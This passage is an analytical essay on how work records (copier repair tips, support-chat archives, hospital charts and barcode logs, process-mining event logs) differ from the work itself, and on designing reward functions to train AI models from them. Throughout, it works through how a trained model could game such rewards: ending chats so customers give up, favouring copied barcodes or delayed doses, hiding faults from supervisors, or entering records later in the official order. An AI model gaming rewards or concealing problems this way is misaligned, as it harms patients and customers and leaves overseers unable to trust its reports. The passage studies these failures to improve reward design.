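Lucy Suchman, another anthropologist at PARC, offered a more general explanation of why procedures and records describe work so poorly. She argued that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. Her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* gives the example of somebody who plans a route through rapids in a canoe. The plan helps them get into a good position, but once in the water they depend on skill and respond to the current. The same applies to instructions. The book's earlier report version (Suchman, 1985) calls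 it an intractable problem to settle in advance what an instruction will mean in a particular situation. Suchman filmed people struggling with a supposedly simple Xerox copier. In one video, which Brand describes, two eminent scientists, one of them a founder of AI research, spent over an hour and a half failing to copy an article.

Her argument also applies to records that people make after the work. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, argues that the orderly procedure visible in an office comes from its workers rather than from a fixed structure behind the work. A set of forms may be complete because somebody tracked down a missing paper and settled what it should have contained. A model trained on the forms would be given the steps in the right order and might learn that following them in order is the whole job.

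This is a strong objection to imitating recorded steps or rewarding a model for each step it completes. It is a weaker objection to rewarding the result, because a model that practises in a realistic setting can depart from the plan and find out what works. But the developer then has to simulate a copier that fails the way real copiers do and a customer who misdescribes the fault, which requires help from someone who knows about those failures.

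Managers often don't know what to contribute, because what they can see of the work depends on their position. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss argue that no work is inherently invisible, and they examine several ways in which it becomes so, including treating domestic workers as if they were not there, separating background work from its setting, and doing work backstage. The technicians' meals were backstage, as are many of the fixes nurses make without reporting them. Cox reports that one of Xerox's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling technicians not to waste time on war stories.

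Making such work visible can also damage it. *A Web on the Wind*, which introduces the journal issue containing Star and Strauss's article, warns that both revealing and concealing expertise can do harm. In an experiment in Colorado, for example, Xerox gave radios to five groups of technicians so they could talk while driving between customers. The technicians insisted that managers not listen, and the district manager agreed. After six months, the technicians said the radios helped with diagnosis, finding parts, training and morale. Head office wanted savings in dollars, and proposed employing fewer technicians and buying cheaper radios with less range.

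### A database the technicians wrote themselves

The best reply to Orr's evidence also comes from Xerox. PARC researchers had spent years building an AI system to diagnose copier faults. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but said it covered only common faults that everybody could already fix. The researchers then decided to collect the technicians' own discoveries in a database called Eureka. Managers at headquarters opposed the project, so the team began in France.

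Each tip in Eureka describes a problem, its cause and a solution. A technician first refines the tip with a local expert. Other technicians and engineers then check it, remove duplicates and consult specialists about doubtful claims before it goes to everybody. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system refused and chose to have their names on their tips instead. They thought payment might encourage people to write many tips instead of good ones, which economists recognize as a problem with paying for the part of a job that is easy to count.

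The researchers tested an early version of Eureka with 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times, and did not differ significantly on the other service measures. The groups were small and matched rather than randomly assigned, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Canada later reported savings of 5% to 8%, and Xerox France went from average or worse to 5% to 20% better than the European average, depending on the product, although other changes may have contributed to the improvement in France.

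Within a year of the French launch, the 1,300 technicians were together adding about one tip a day and each consulting the system more than twice a week, or over 350 consultations for every new tip. Only 20% of them had contributed. Much of what Orr found in conversation could evidently be written down, if the people who knew it decided what to write and their colleagues checked it.

Cox accepts that Eureka worked but argues that it changed the knowledge it collected. The stories Orr described were spoken and improvised by several people. They were about customers as well as machines, and drew on the history of particular copiers in particular offices. Eureka's tips were fixed, technical and meant to apply everywhere, so a technician could not learn from such a database that the copier on the third floor has always behaved oddly. Cox had no inside knowledge of Xerox and relied on comparing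 published accounts, but his list of what was lost is mostly convincing.

Describing the database as purely technical goes too far. Brand reproduces a tip about coated paper that jams in one tray. The tip contradicts the official training on which way to load the paper, tells the technician to teach the customer how to check for curl, and ends with the writer's name and an invitation to get in touch with questions. At least some tips therefore included care for the customer and a way to reach the writer. A company that scrubbed the database for sale would delete the name first, so readers would no longer know whom to ask.

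A vetted tip is much more useful to a developer than a ticket, because it states the cause and somebody has checked it. The developer could write a rubric that gives credit for identifying the cause before replacing parts, or include the fault in a simulated copier. But this method depends on people being willing to write tips. One veteran technician phoned in an idea for installing a machine, later saw it in a company bulletin under the name of the person who had taken the call, and never submitted another.

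### An assistant trained on support chats

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, tests whether a model can recover skill from records that nobody wrote for that purpose. The version published in 2025 covers 5,172 customer support agents at a business software company, who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. Some agents received an AI assistant, based on a version of GPT-3, that read the conversation in real time and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could send, change or ignore the suggestions.

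The assistant's developer had trained it on earlier chats, labelled by whether the agent had resolved the problem, how long the agent had taken, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. With these labels, the developer could look for what good agents did differently, rather than have the assistant imitate good and bad agents alike. The developer also trained the assistant to favour replies that showed empathy and to avoid unprofessional language.

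The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained roughly 30%. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did about as well as agents with over six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

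Agents who had used the software kept some of their improvement when it broke down and suggestions stopped, which suggests that they had learned from it and were not only typing faster. Weaker agents' language also became more like that of stronger agents. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which any one agent seldom sees but which appear often enough in the archive for a model to learn from. Orr's technicians told war stories for the same purpose, so that each could learn from faults that others had seen.

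The skill in this job was easier to recover than the copier technicians' skill, partly because the transcript contains nearly all of an agent's dealings with the customer, including the questions that narrow down the problem. An agent may also ask a colleague for help or look at another program, but the result usually appears in the transcript. *Evolving with Notes*, a study of another support department, describes how a shared database changed the way staff collaborated and spread knowledge. A model trained on a written record misses less when colleagues already use that record to work together.

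The outcome of a support chat is known quickly, often before the chat ends. Thousands of agents handle similar problems, so a model can compare good approaches with poor ones. In copier repair, by contrast, the hardest faults were new, and the few people who had met one might never have written it down.

The agents using the assistant also corrected for what the model had not learned. If it suggested a standard fix that the customer had just tried, the agent could skip it. The 15% gain therefore measures agents and model together, and we can't infer how well the model would have done alone. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, so a current one might do very well alone, but it would still need a reward that penalises the mistakes the agents used to catch.

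The results for the best agents are harder to interpret. The suggestions may have distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they would have written a better one. Either would be a problem for later training, because the top agents' chats supplied the examples that made the assistant useful. If they begin to send its suggestions, the next archive of chats will contain fewer replies they wrote themselves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also ask whether companies should compensate these agents, whose knowledge helps everyone else.

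### Rewarding resolved tickets and short chats

The study used resolutions per hour to measure how well people worked. As a reward function for a model that works alone, the same measure would have serious faults. In an invented example, a careful agent takes 40 minutes per chat and solves 90% of the problems. A hasty one sends a standard reply, ends the chat after 10 minutes and solves 20%. Another 50% of its customers give up and do not come back, so the system marks their tickets as resolved too. The recorded rate per hour is

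60 × (share marked as resolved) / (minutes per chat)

This gives the careful agent 60 × 0.9 / 40 = 1.35 and the hasty one 60 × 0.7 / 10 = 4.2. The hasty agent scores about three times as high, although it solves only 1.2 problems an hour and leaves three customers an hour with nothing. Training would push a model toward whatever makes customers give up quietly, such as confident but useless instructions or a long list of things to try.

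Rewarding only short handling time would be worse, since the quickest way to end a conversation is to refuse to help. If the reward counted only resolution, the model would have no reason to rush, but it would still be rewarded when customers gave up.

Commercial definitions of a resolution can include customers who gave up. Intercom, which charges for each resolution by its support agent, Fin, has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for further help. This is reasonable for billing because satisfied customers often leave without saying so. If the same definition were used as a training signal, it would also reward an agent when a customer leaves in frustration.

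The payments company Klarna provides some evidence from a deployed agent. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, that customers were finishing in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality, and that it was recruiting people for customer service again.

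Both accounts come from the company, neither includes a controlled comparison, and both concern models older than the strongest current ones. But they can both be true, because repeat enquiries fall when a company solves more problems or when customers stop expecting an answer. Klarna's announcement gave no way to tell how much of the drop came from each.

Callbacks were probably a better measure at Xerox. An office with a broken copier will nearly always call again, because people keep trying to use it. Somebody with a small billing error may decide it isn't worth another chat. A developer can therefore rely more on silence when the problem is impossible to ignore. For other problems, it would be better to check the result directly, for example by testing whether the refund arrived or the customer's software now runs, and to contact a sample of customers who left without confirming that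 their problem was solved.

The reward function needs a separate rule for handing a customer over to a person. If every handover scores zero, the model will learn to hold on to customers it can't help, but if every handover counts as a success, it will learn to pass on anything difficult, like the worker with the six-minute ticket. A grader could instead read the conversation after the handover and give credit when the person who takes over can continue without asking the customer to explain everything again. In chat support, unlike at Sachs's telephone company, this part of the conversation is usually recorded.

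## Hospital charts and medication scanning

Hospital staff document their work under stricter rules than copier technicians or support agents. A nurse who gives a drug must record which drug, how much, when and to whom, and in many hospitals a scanner checks the entry. The record can still be wrong, because staff can complete every field without doing what the entries imply.

### Files written for colleagues

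For a study published in 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his team went through the files of 661 cases to try to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. His chapter about the study, translated into German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), reports that almost every file gave the patient's sex and 91% gave an age, but education was missing from 61% and occupation from 56%. In about 20% of cases, the team could not discover why the clinic had turned an applicant down, which was close to the study's main question. They gave up on some topics, including how many appointments patients had missed and what kind of treatment the clinic had recommended.

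Garfinkel did not blame carelessness, because other clinics' files had the same gaps and attempts at reform had not removed them. Some information took too long to collect, since a clinician can see roughly how old a patient is but has to ask about past jobs. Staff also couldn't predict who might later use a file to check on them, so they had reason to be careful about what they wrote. Even cooperative staff could distort a case. If a form required a yes or a no and neither was right, the clinician could pick one anyway or write a note in the margin, but too many questions had this problem to write a note for each. And when the clinic changed a procedure, the terms on an unchanged form could take on a different meaning.

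His main explanation was that staff kept the files much as a lawyer collects papers for a case. If somebody later questioned a patient's treatment, a colleague could use the files to show that the clinic had met its obligations. To make sense of the notes, that colleague had to know the people they mentioned, the people who wrote them, and how the clinic worked. By contrast, anyone who knows bookkeeping can read a record of loan instalments and spot a missing payment, because the balance is wrong.

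Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, quote a typical note from a Dutch cancer ward. The doctor gives the number of days since the patient got his bone marrow cells back, mentions antibiotics started the night before, and writes "Origin?" The doctor is asking what caused the patient's fever, but the note doesn't mention a fever.

Any grader, even a hired doctor, is an outsider to the ward. A current language model could read this patient's whole record, about 120 pages, and find the fever in the temperature chart. But it would lack what Garfinkel's readers knew from working in the clinic, so it might mark down good care because the notes are short. Approving poor care is a more worrying mistake. Staff compiled the files partly to show that they had treated patients properly, so a grader that looks for evidence of proper treatment will usually find it. If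 a developer used this grader to train a model that writes notes, the model would learn to write notes that are easy to defend. Algorithms that infer treatment rewards from charts start with the same kind of record.

Garfinkel studied one clinic and did not measure how often its files misrepresented the care. Parts of a hospital chart are much more like the loan record. Berg and Bowker describe laboratory results arranged in columns by date, which a doctor can follow back day by day. But they argue that the chart also shapes the work. Nurses on the ward took each patient's temperature every eight hours, and the chart was divided into eight-hour periods. A model trained on these charts could learn to keep to the schedule without learning when a patient needs checking sooner.

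### What a completed scan proves

Barcode scanning seems to avoid Garfinkel's problem because a machine makes the entry. The nurse scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the patient's orders. The nurse then gives the dose and documents it. A nurse who can't scan a barcode, or who disagrees with an alert, can override the system and enter a reason.

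Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff used these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of what could go wrong, and examined a month of logs from four hospitals. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they documented and 4.2% of the patients. In more than three quarters of the medication overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan but did not specify whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

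Many workarounds, unlike overrides, leave no mark in the log. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround, 13 with the help of direct observation and only three with the help of the logs. In the examples below, the log can look entirely normal.

| What the nurse did | What the log shows | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's barcode on a doorjamb, a clipboard or the nurse's own belt | The right patient | Somebody else got the medicine |
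| Scanned one package several times for a dose made up of several tablets | The full dose of the right drug | One tablet was a different drug or strength |
| Documented the dose before the patient took it | A dose given | The patient never swallowed it |
| Scanned a 10 mg morphine syringe and gave the 4 mg ordered | 10 mg given | The record overstates the dose |

Some nurses left the computer cart in the corridor because it didn't fit into the room, and took only the scanner to the bedside. If they scanned the wrong patient, the computer raised an alert where they couldn't see it.

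Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of these workarounds and found no malice. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries had died, and some medicines had a label over the barcode reminding staff to scan it. Some workarounds may have helped patients, for example by getting them an urgent drug at once or letting them sleep. The study did not measure how often each type occurred or how many patients it harmed. The nurses knew observers were watching, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual.

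Scanning also prevented mistakes. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do, for example by fetching a different medicine. That is nearly four such alerts for every 1,000 scans of a medicine or patient, so a completed scan is some evidence of safe care.

The override rates come from 2005 and are a poor guide to current ones, but the workarounds continued. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reports that a later observational study found barcode problems still rampant. It also describes the first nurse its writers watched using their hospital's new system. The label on the medicine was smudged, so the nurse copied the label from the ordering software, which made the check useless. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises another study in which pharmacists also used workarounds.

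### A reward for scanning before the dose

Suppose a developer trains a model to plan medication rounds and tell nurses what to do next. An obvious reward function is the share of doses for which the log contains matching scans of the medicine and the patient before the dose:

r = doses with both scans / doses given

In an invented example, a ward gives 100 doses, and for six of them the patient's wristband is unreadable. Under one plan, the nurses scan every wristband they can. For the other six doses, they ask the patient's name and date of birth, then override the system. They check every patient's identity and score 0.94. Under another plan, the nurses print copies of the patients' barcodes and scan them in the corridor. Training would favour this second plan because it scores 1, even though the nurses check nobody's identity.

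Another fault is that the formula leaves out doses nobody gives, so if a patient's wristband is unreadable, the model can raise its score by postponing the dose until somebody replaces the wristband. Waiting is sensible for a vitamin tablet but dangerous for an urgent antibiotic. The model would also learn to delay the urgent drugs that nurses sometimes have to give before the order is in the system.

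Deducting points for overrides would strengthen both habits. The developer might instead reward alerts that led a nurse to change course, since these are the best evidence in the log that scanning prevented a mistake. But the model could earn that reward by first sending nurses to the bedside with the wrong medicine.

On a ward with no spare barcodes, the original reward would be fairly accurate, since a patient scan requires going to the patient. Even there, the model might learn to get scans logged rather than get patients identified. That goal would become visible only when the model moved to a ward with spare barcodes.

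Koppel and colleagues used the override logs to decide what to observe in person next, which suggests a partial remedy. A developer could have somebody observe a random sample of doses and count how many of the logged scans involved a wristband on the right patient. Software can flag some of the other scans, for example when a nurse appears to scan patients at opposite ends of a ward within seconds. The observer would have to return after training, because a model that has learned to favour copied barcodes makes the log less reliable than it was at the first check. Rewarding the model for getting damaged wristbands replaced promptly would also help, because it removes one of the main reasons for overriding the system.

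### Problems that nurses fixed and didn't report

Hospitals want to record scanning, but nurses also do a great deal of repair work that no form covers. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They still saw 194 failures, or about four every five hours. Of these, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for an unneeded procedure. The other 166 were problems that interrupted the nurse's work, including missing supplies, broken equipment and wrong information.

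For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue the patient's care and did nothing to prevent the problem from happening again. Tucker and Edmondson included in the other 7% any case where the nurse drew attention to the problem, even just by mentioning it to a manager. A developer with every written report from these wards would therefore find at most about 12 of the 166 problems.

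One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. The patients' charts would show nothing unusual, since the patients got clean beds. The supply records would understate how much linen her own unit needed and overstate how much the other unit needed. A model that learned to order supplies from these records would repeat the shortage.

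Nurses had several reasons not to report such problems. Reporting took time away from patients, and nurses already lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have prevented. Many were proud of coping, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions by themselves. Asking for help could also look like incompetence. When nurses needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than whoever could best correct the problem.

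In one of the rare exceptions, an intensive care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him in his specialised bed, which intensive care needed back. The cancer nurse returned the bed and also rang the intensive care manager to explain what had happened so that it wouldn't happen again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

A reward for completed tasks would give her full credit for returning the bed and none for the call. A reward that deducted points for every reported problem would be worse, since the easiest way to improve the score is to stop reporting. Managers' ratings might not help either. Tucker and Edmondson observe that most managers' ideal employee copes with shortages without bothering anybody, while a hospital learns more from a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply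 department. A model trained on such ratings could learn to hide faults from its supervisors, without any intention to deceive them, because quiet fixes score well.

A simulated ward could reward a model both for solving a patient's problem and for reporting it. The developer would remove the linen from a cupboard, then check whether the patient got a clean bed and whether the model notified the department that should have delivered the linen. The reward would need some limit on trivial reports, or the model would learn to report everything. Choosing which problems to include would be harder, because hospital records contain so few of them. Tucker and Edmondson's observations would be a much better source.

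### Giving nurses' work a name

According to Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, nurses find the notes they use in giving care more useful than the documents they produce for administration, but most of the care notes stay out of the patient's medical record. Official nursing notes were traditionally the first records a hospital destroyed after a patient left, according to *Classifying Nursing Work* by Bowker, Star and Spasser, and hospital accounts often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room.

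The Nursing Interventions Classification was an attempt to make this work visible by giving it standard names. *Nursing interventions classification (NIC)* (1995) describes a list of 336 treatments, published as a book in 1992. Each has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough Enhancement", for example, covers activities that help a patient's breathing. The designers hoped hospitals would use the list to compare nursing between wards and study its results. They also wanted to protect the profession, because a hospital may conclude it needs fewer nurses if it can't see what they do.

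Names like these would help someone writing a rubric. A rubric based on the classification could include calming a frightened patient and explaining a treatment, which one drawn from a doctor's orders would probably leave out.

However, Bowker and colleagues warn that once nurses' tasks are listed separately, managers might give the "unskilled" ones to other staff. A nurse can notice the beginnings of a bed sore while doing seemingly unskilled work such as washing a patient. A reward that scored each task separately would have the same fault, since it would credit the wash and the treatment of the sore but not the observation that led from one to the other.

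The standard wording also affected what nurses recorded. Nurses at one test site compared learning the classification and its new computer system to visiting a foreign country, and felt they had gone from experts to novices. The team introducing the system suspected that nurses sometimes chose from the terms already on the screen instead of searching for the right one. If so, a model trained on their entries would learn which terms the software displayed first as well as what nurses did. Garfinkel had seen the same thing with paper forms, which staff used as a guide to what to report as well as a place to report it.

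The designers left the smaller activities within each treatment loosely specified to preserve nurses' discretion. That is sensible for nurses, but it makes grading difficult. If the criterion is only that the nurse performed Cough Enhancement, a tick in the record satisfies it, even if the nurse did it badly. A criterion that lists every step penalises a nurse who skips one because the patient is exhausted. Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that more detailed criteria wouldn't fully solve this problem.

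Bowker and colleagues point out that it is also hard to prove that a classification leaves something out, because records coded with it contain only its existing categories. More records would not reveal a missing category, so somebody has to notice the work and argue for including it. When one of the researchers behind the classification wanted to add "culture brokerage", she first had to get it into the research literature as something nurses were already doing.

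## Business event logs and process mining

The software that runs a hospital, a warehouse or an insurance office usually stores a row whenever somebody completes a step. These rows form an event log, which process mining tools use to reconstruct how the work ran. Each row needs a case identifier (such as a claim number), an activity name and a time. The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining's *Process Mining Manifesto*, a 2011 statement by researchers and software vendors, distinguishes three uses. Discovery builds a model of the process from the log alone. Conformance checking compares the log with an existing model, such as the official procedure. Enhancement adds information to a model, such as where cases get stuck.

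Event logs seem convenient for training because each row already pairs a situation (the case so far) with an action (the next step). They also show a job moving from one department to another, which a recording of one person's screen or active windows can't show.

### From rows to a map

This invented log covers three claims at the insurance office. Claim 101 is the burst pipe.

| Claim | Activity | Time |
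|---|---|---|
| 101 | Open file | Mon 9:00 |
| 101 | Request report | Mon 9:04 |
| 101 | Approve payment | Mon 9:22 |
| 102 | Open file | Mon 10:00 |
| 102 | Request report | Mon 10:10 |
| 102 | Receive report | Thu 14:00 |
| 102 | Approve payment | Thu 14:30 |
| 103 | Open file | Tue 9:00 |
| 103 | Request report | Tue 9:15 |
| 103 | Receive report | Fri 11:00 |
| 103 | Reject claim | Fri 11:20 |

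To draw the simplest kind of process map, a program sorts each claim's rows by time and counts how often one activity directly follows another. Here it finds:

- open file → request report: 3
- request report → receive report: 2
- request report → approve payment: 1
- receive report → approve payment: 1
- receive report → reject claim: 1

The program labels each arrow with its count and can add the average delay, which is about three days for a report to arrive. The map shows that somebody once paid without waiting for the report, but not the telephone call that made this reasonable. In a log of ten thousand claims, the arrow for that payment might disappear too. The manifesto mentions removing rare activities and outlier cases to prepare a log, and notes that analysts also call exceptional behaviour "noise".

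Simple maps also handle parallel work badly. If three checks can happen in any order, the map has arrows between them in every direction, so it seems to allow someone to repeat one check and skip the others. Ten such activities have 3,628,800 possible orders. Better algorithms recognise parallel steps, but a reward for following the most common order would penalise every other order for no reason.

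### Two orders in one van

A process map also depends on what the analyst treats as a case. Suppose a customer places two orders, and the warehouse sends both in one delivery with one invoice:

| Time | Activity | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:00 | Place order | Order 1 |
| Tue 9:00 | Place order | Order 2 |
| Tue 14:00 | Pack goods | Order 1 |
| Wed 14:00 | Pack goods | Order 2 |
| Thu 10:00 | Deliver | Orders 1 and 2, delivery A |
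| Fri 10:00 | Send invoice | Orders 1 and 2, delivery A, invoice B |

If each order is a case, each gets a tidy four-step history, but the six events become eight because the delivery and the invoice each appear twice. A van trip that cost 60 then seems to have cost 120.

If the delivery is the case, the log contains one history: place, place, pack, pack, deliver, invoice. This removes the double counting, but now it looks as if somebody placed the same order twice and packed it twice. The only arrow from placing to packing joins the placing of order 2 to the packing of order 1, which gives a delay of 5 hours, although each order waited 29 hours.

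Process mining researchers call these two problems convergence and divergence (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns*, 2026). In convergence, one event belongs to several cases, as the delivery does in the first view. In divergence, one case contains several instances of the same activity, as in the second view.

The choice of case affects whether a reward credits coordination between orders. Somebody held order 1 for 44 hours after packing so that it could share a van with order 2. Suppose a developer treats each order as a case and rewards fast orders and low delivery costs. The wait lowers the reward for order 1, but sharing the van doesn't raise the reward for either order, because each is charged for a full trip either way. A model trained on this reward would therefore learn to send the orders in separate vans.

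Process mining addresses this with the object-centric event log, which stores each event once and lists everything it concerns, as in the table above. Software can then trace the orders, the delivery and the invoice in one model and count the van trip once. Analysts can also switch views without extracting the data again.

These logs depend on correct links between events and objects. Sadeghianasl and colleagues give the example of a patient who moves from the emergency department to intensive care. Intensive care staff order and carry out lab tests, but the data links the tests to the emergency visit. The intensive care record then has a long, unexplained gap before the first specialist consultation. A reward for shortening that gap would push a model to hurry a consultation that might depend on the tests.

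### Late entries and crowded forms

The manifesto rates event logs from one star to five:

| Stars | What the rating means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic, reliable and complete, with a clear definition of every event | Annotated logs from process management systems |
| 4 | Automatic, reliable and complete, with explicit cases and activities | Logs from ordinary workflow systems |
| 3 | Automatic and correct, but possibly incomplete | Tables in company-wide business software |
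| 2 | A by-product of a system that staff can bypass | Service engineers' worksheets, error logs |
| 1 | Usually entered by hand, with events that may be missing or wrong | Paper medical records, notes sent round with documents |

According to the manifesto, results based on logs at the bottom two levels are not trustworthy. A highly rated log can still leave out part of the job, because completeness is relative to a chosen scope. Omitting the call to the surveyor would not lower the claims log's rating unless somebody had decided that the log should include calls.

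*Event Log Imperfection Patterns* (Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) uses a more detailed scheme, which Bose, Mans and van der Aalst published in 2013. The scheme sorts defects into 27 kinds by whether the data is missing, incorrect, imprecise or irrelevant, and by which part of the log is affected, such as the case, the activity name or the time. In the claims office, an approval that nobody entered would be missing data, and a tick for a report that hadn't arrived would be incorrect data. A date without a time is imprecise, and it hides the order of that day's events. Irrelevant data includes events unrelated to the process under study.

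Suriadi and colleagues describe 11 patterns that they and others have repeatedly found in real logs, each with a way to detect it, a remedy and the remedy's side effects. Some patterns concern names, such as two labels for the same activity or one label for two activities. Another is form-based event capture, in which saving one form creates several events. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature at 8:00, measures blood pressure at 8:20, asks about pain at 8:40 and saves the form at 9:00. The log may show three events at 9:00, listed in the order of the boxes on the form. A model trained on this log to predict the next step would learn the order of the boxes. An analyst can remove the false order by merging the three events into one, but this doesn't recover the order in which the nurse worked.

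Work done on paper causes a similar problem. *Data Quality Problems in Process Mining and What to Do About Them* (2016), published by the process mining software vendor Fluxicon, describes employees who worked on claim files at their desks, put them on a pile and entered everything into the computer at the end of the week. A developer who trusted the recorded times would conclude that nothing happened for most of the week and that employees then settled each claim within minutes. A model rewarded for matching that record would learn to delay claims until the end of the week.

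### Which workarounds leave a trace

Late entry is also one of six kinds of workaround that Outmazgin identified in 25 interviews at five organisations. Outmazgin and Soffer, in *Business Process Workarounds*, asked which of the six an analyst could find in a log:

| Workaround | Example | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing steps | Ordering goods before anyone approves the purchase | A step appears without the one that should come before it |
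| Choosing details that fit an easier path | Splitting a large purchase to stay under an approval limit | None |
| Changing data after a decision | Raising the quantity once a manager has approved it | A change with no new approval after it |
| Doing somebody else's step | Choosing the supplier on the purchasing clerk's behalf | A name that isn't on the list of authorised people |
| Creating a fictitious record | Registering an applicant who hasn't registered, to arrange an interview | None |
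| Working first and reporting later | Placing an order while an approval is pending | A long wait, then several steps within minutes |

Detecting even the four detectable kinds requires outside knowledge, such as the official order of steps and which data each decision depended on. The other two produce cases that look entirely normal. An analyst who already knows that people split purchases can search for pairs of small requests, but would find nothing in the log to prompt that search otherwise.

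Outmazgin and Soffer applied their rules to two years of logs from five purchasing processes. Bypassed steps appeared in 5.1% of purchase requests at an academic organisation, 53.2% at a manufacturer and 75.3% at a medical equipment seller, where 68.1% of requests also showed signs of late reporting. In one such request, a director's approval took 15 days, and the two remaining steps took less than a minute each. People had probably gone ahead with the work long before the approval arrived.

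These rates may be too high or too low. If somebody changed a quantity and got a new approval by email or telephone, the system has no record of the approval, so the rule wrongly flags the case. None of the rules will detect an order placed by telephone if somebody entered the steps later, in the right order and at plausible intervals.

*A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds* (Outmazgin and Soffer, 2014), the longer version of the study, looks for causes of the work-arounds. Across 20 activities, people bypassed an activity more often the longer it took relative to the whole process (a correlation of 0.613). The exact figure is uncertain with so few activities, but it fits the interviews, in which people gave delays as one of their main reasons. A developer can therefore learn something from the bypasses about the procedure as well as about the people who ignore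 it.

Researchers have since tried this in hospitals, where some workarounds, such as scanning a spare copy of a patient's barcode, leave a normal-looking log. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues studied eight workarounds in a Dutch hospital using interviews, observation and process mining. They showed that data can be used to measure how often a wide variety of workarounds occur, once someone has found them by talking to staff and watching them work.

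In *Putting the SWORD to the Test*, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) assembled 22 patterns that might indicate a workaround, such as an unusual duration or a repeated step. Thirteen of these require no knowledge of the particular process. They applied patterns of this kind to data from two departments of a university hospital in Utrecht and asked experts about the suspicious cases. This uncovered 11 types of workaround and took less of the experts' time than interviewing them from scratch. It doesn't show how many workarounds the patterns missed, because the experts saw only the cases that the patterns flagged.

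A workaround from the earlier research behind these patterns shows why the experts are needed. After an operation, a physician should register the patient's medication but sometimes doesn't. A nurse on the ward notices, telephones until the physician is free, and enters a one-off prescription so the patient can have the medicine. A rule about authorised users would flag the nurse, who fixed the problem, but not the physician, whose omission leaves no entry in the log. The researchers judged the workaround bad for cost, time and quality, so a reward function shouldn't encourage it. But the penalty should be for the physician's missing prescription, and a developer would probably have to talk to a nurse to know that.

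### Learning the next step from a log

Process mining can also recommend what to do in an open case. Van der Aalst's *No AI Without PI!* (2025) calls systems that choose actions to serve a set goal prescriptive AI. His example is a program that decides who gets credit, with the goal of maximising the number of customers who repay minus the number who don't. That goal could serve directly as a reward function, because the log eventually shows who repaid.

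To build a recommender by reinforcement learning, a developer can treat the case so far as the situation, the next activity as the action, and the result of the finished case as the reward. In the simplest version, the value of taking step a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = average reward of the logged cases in which somebody took step a in situation s

and the system recommends the step with the highest value. Fuller methods also account for better choices later in the case. The reward might be profit, a penalty for each day the case stays open, or a fixed amount for a good ending.

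Suppose the insurance office gives a claim a reward of 1 if the claimant is paid within a week and the file doesn't reopen, and 0 otherwise. In 100 logged claims, the handlers paid as soon as they had requested the report, and 95 of these earned the reward. In another 100, they waited for the report, and 60 earned it. The handlers had paid at once only when the surveyor reassured them over the telephone, and had waited when a claim was doubtful. Because the claims paid at once earned the reward more often, the recommender would advise paying at once, even on doubtful claims.

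The usual ways of testing a recommender on past data would not catch this. If the developer set aside part of the log and compared the cases that matched the recommendation with those that didn't, the first group would again do better, for the same hidden reason. A simulator built from the log would have the same fault, since it would give every immediate payment a 95% chance of success. The developer could find the error by giving the advice in a random half of live claims and checking the results, including what the surveyor eventually found. Starting to log the telephone calls would be cheaper but less conclusive.

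### Rewarding the official path

Outcomes take time to arrive, so a developer might prefer to reward conformity, which software can check as soon as a case closes. A simple version is

r = steps taken when the official procedure allowed them / all steps taken

Outmazgin and Soffer describe a customer who needs goods urgently while a truck heading that way is about to leave. An employee may load the goods at once and do the paperwork afterwards. If the official order is to register the order, register the delivery and then load, there are three ways to handle the case:

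| What happens | Order of entries in the log | Reward | When the goods leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork first, and the truck leaves without the goods | Order, delivery, loading | 3/3 | Tomorrow |
| Loading first, with honest entries | Loading, order, delivery | 2/3 | Today |
| Loading first, with entries made later in the official order | Order, delivery, loading | 3/3 | Today |

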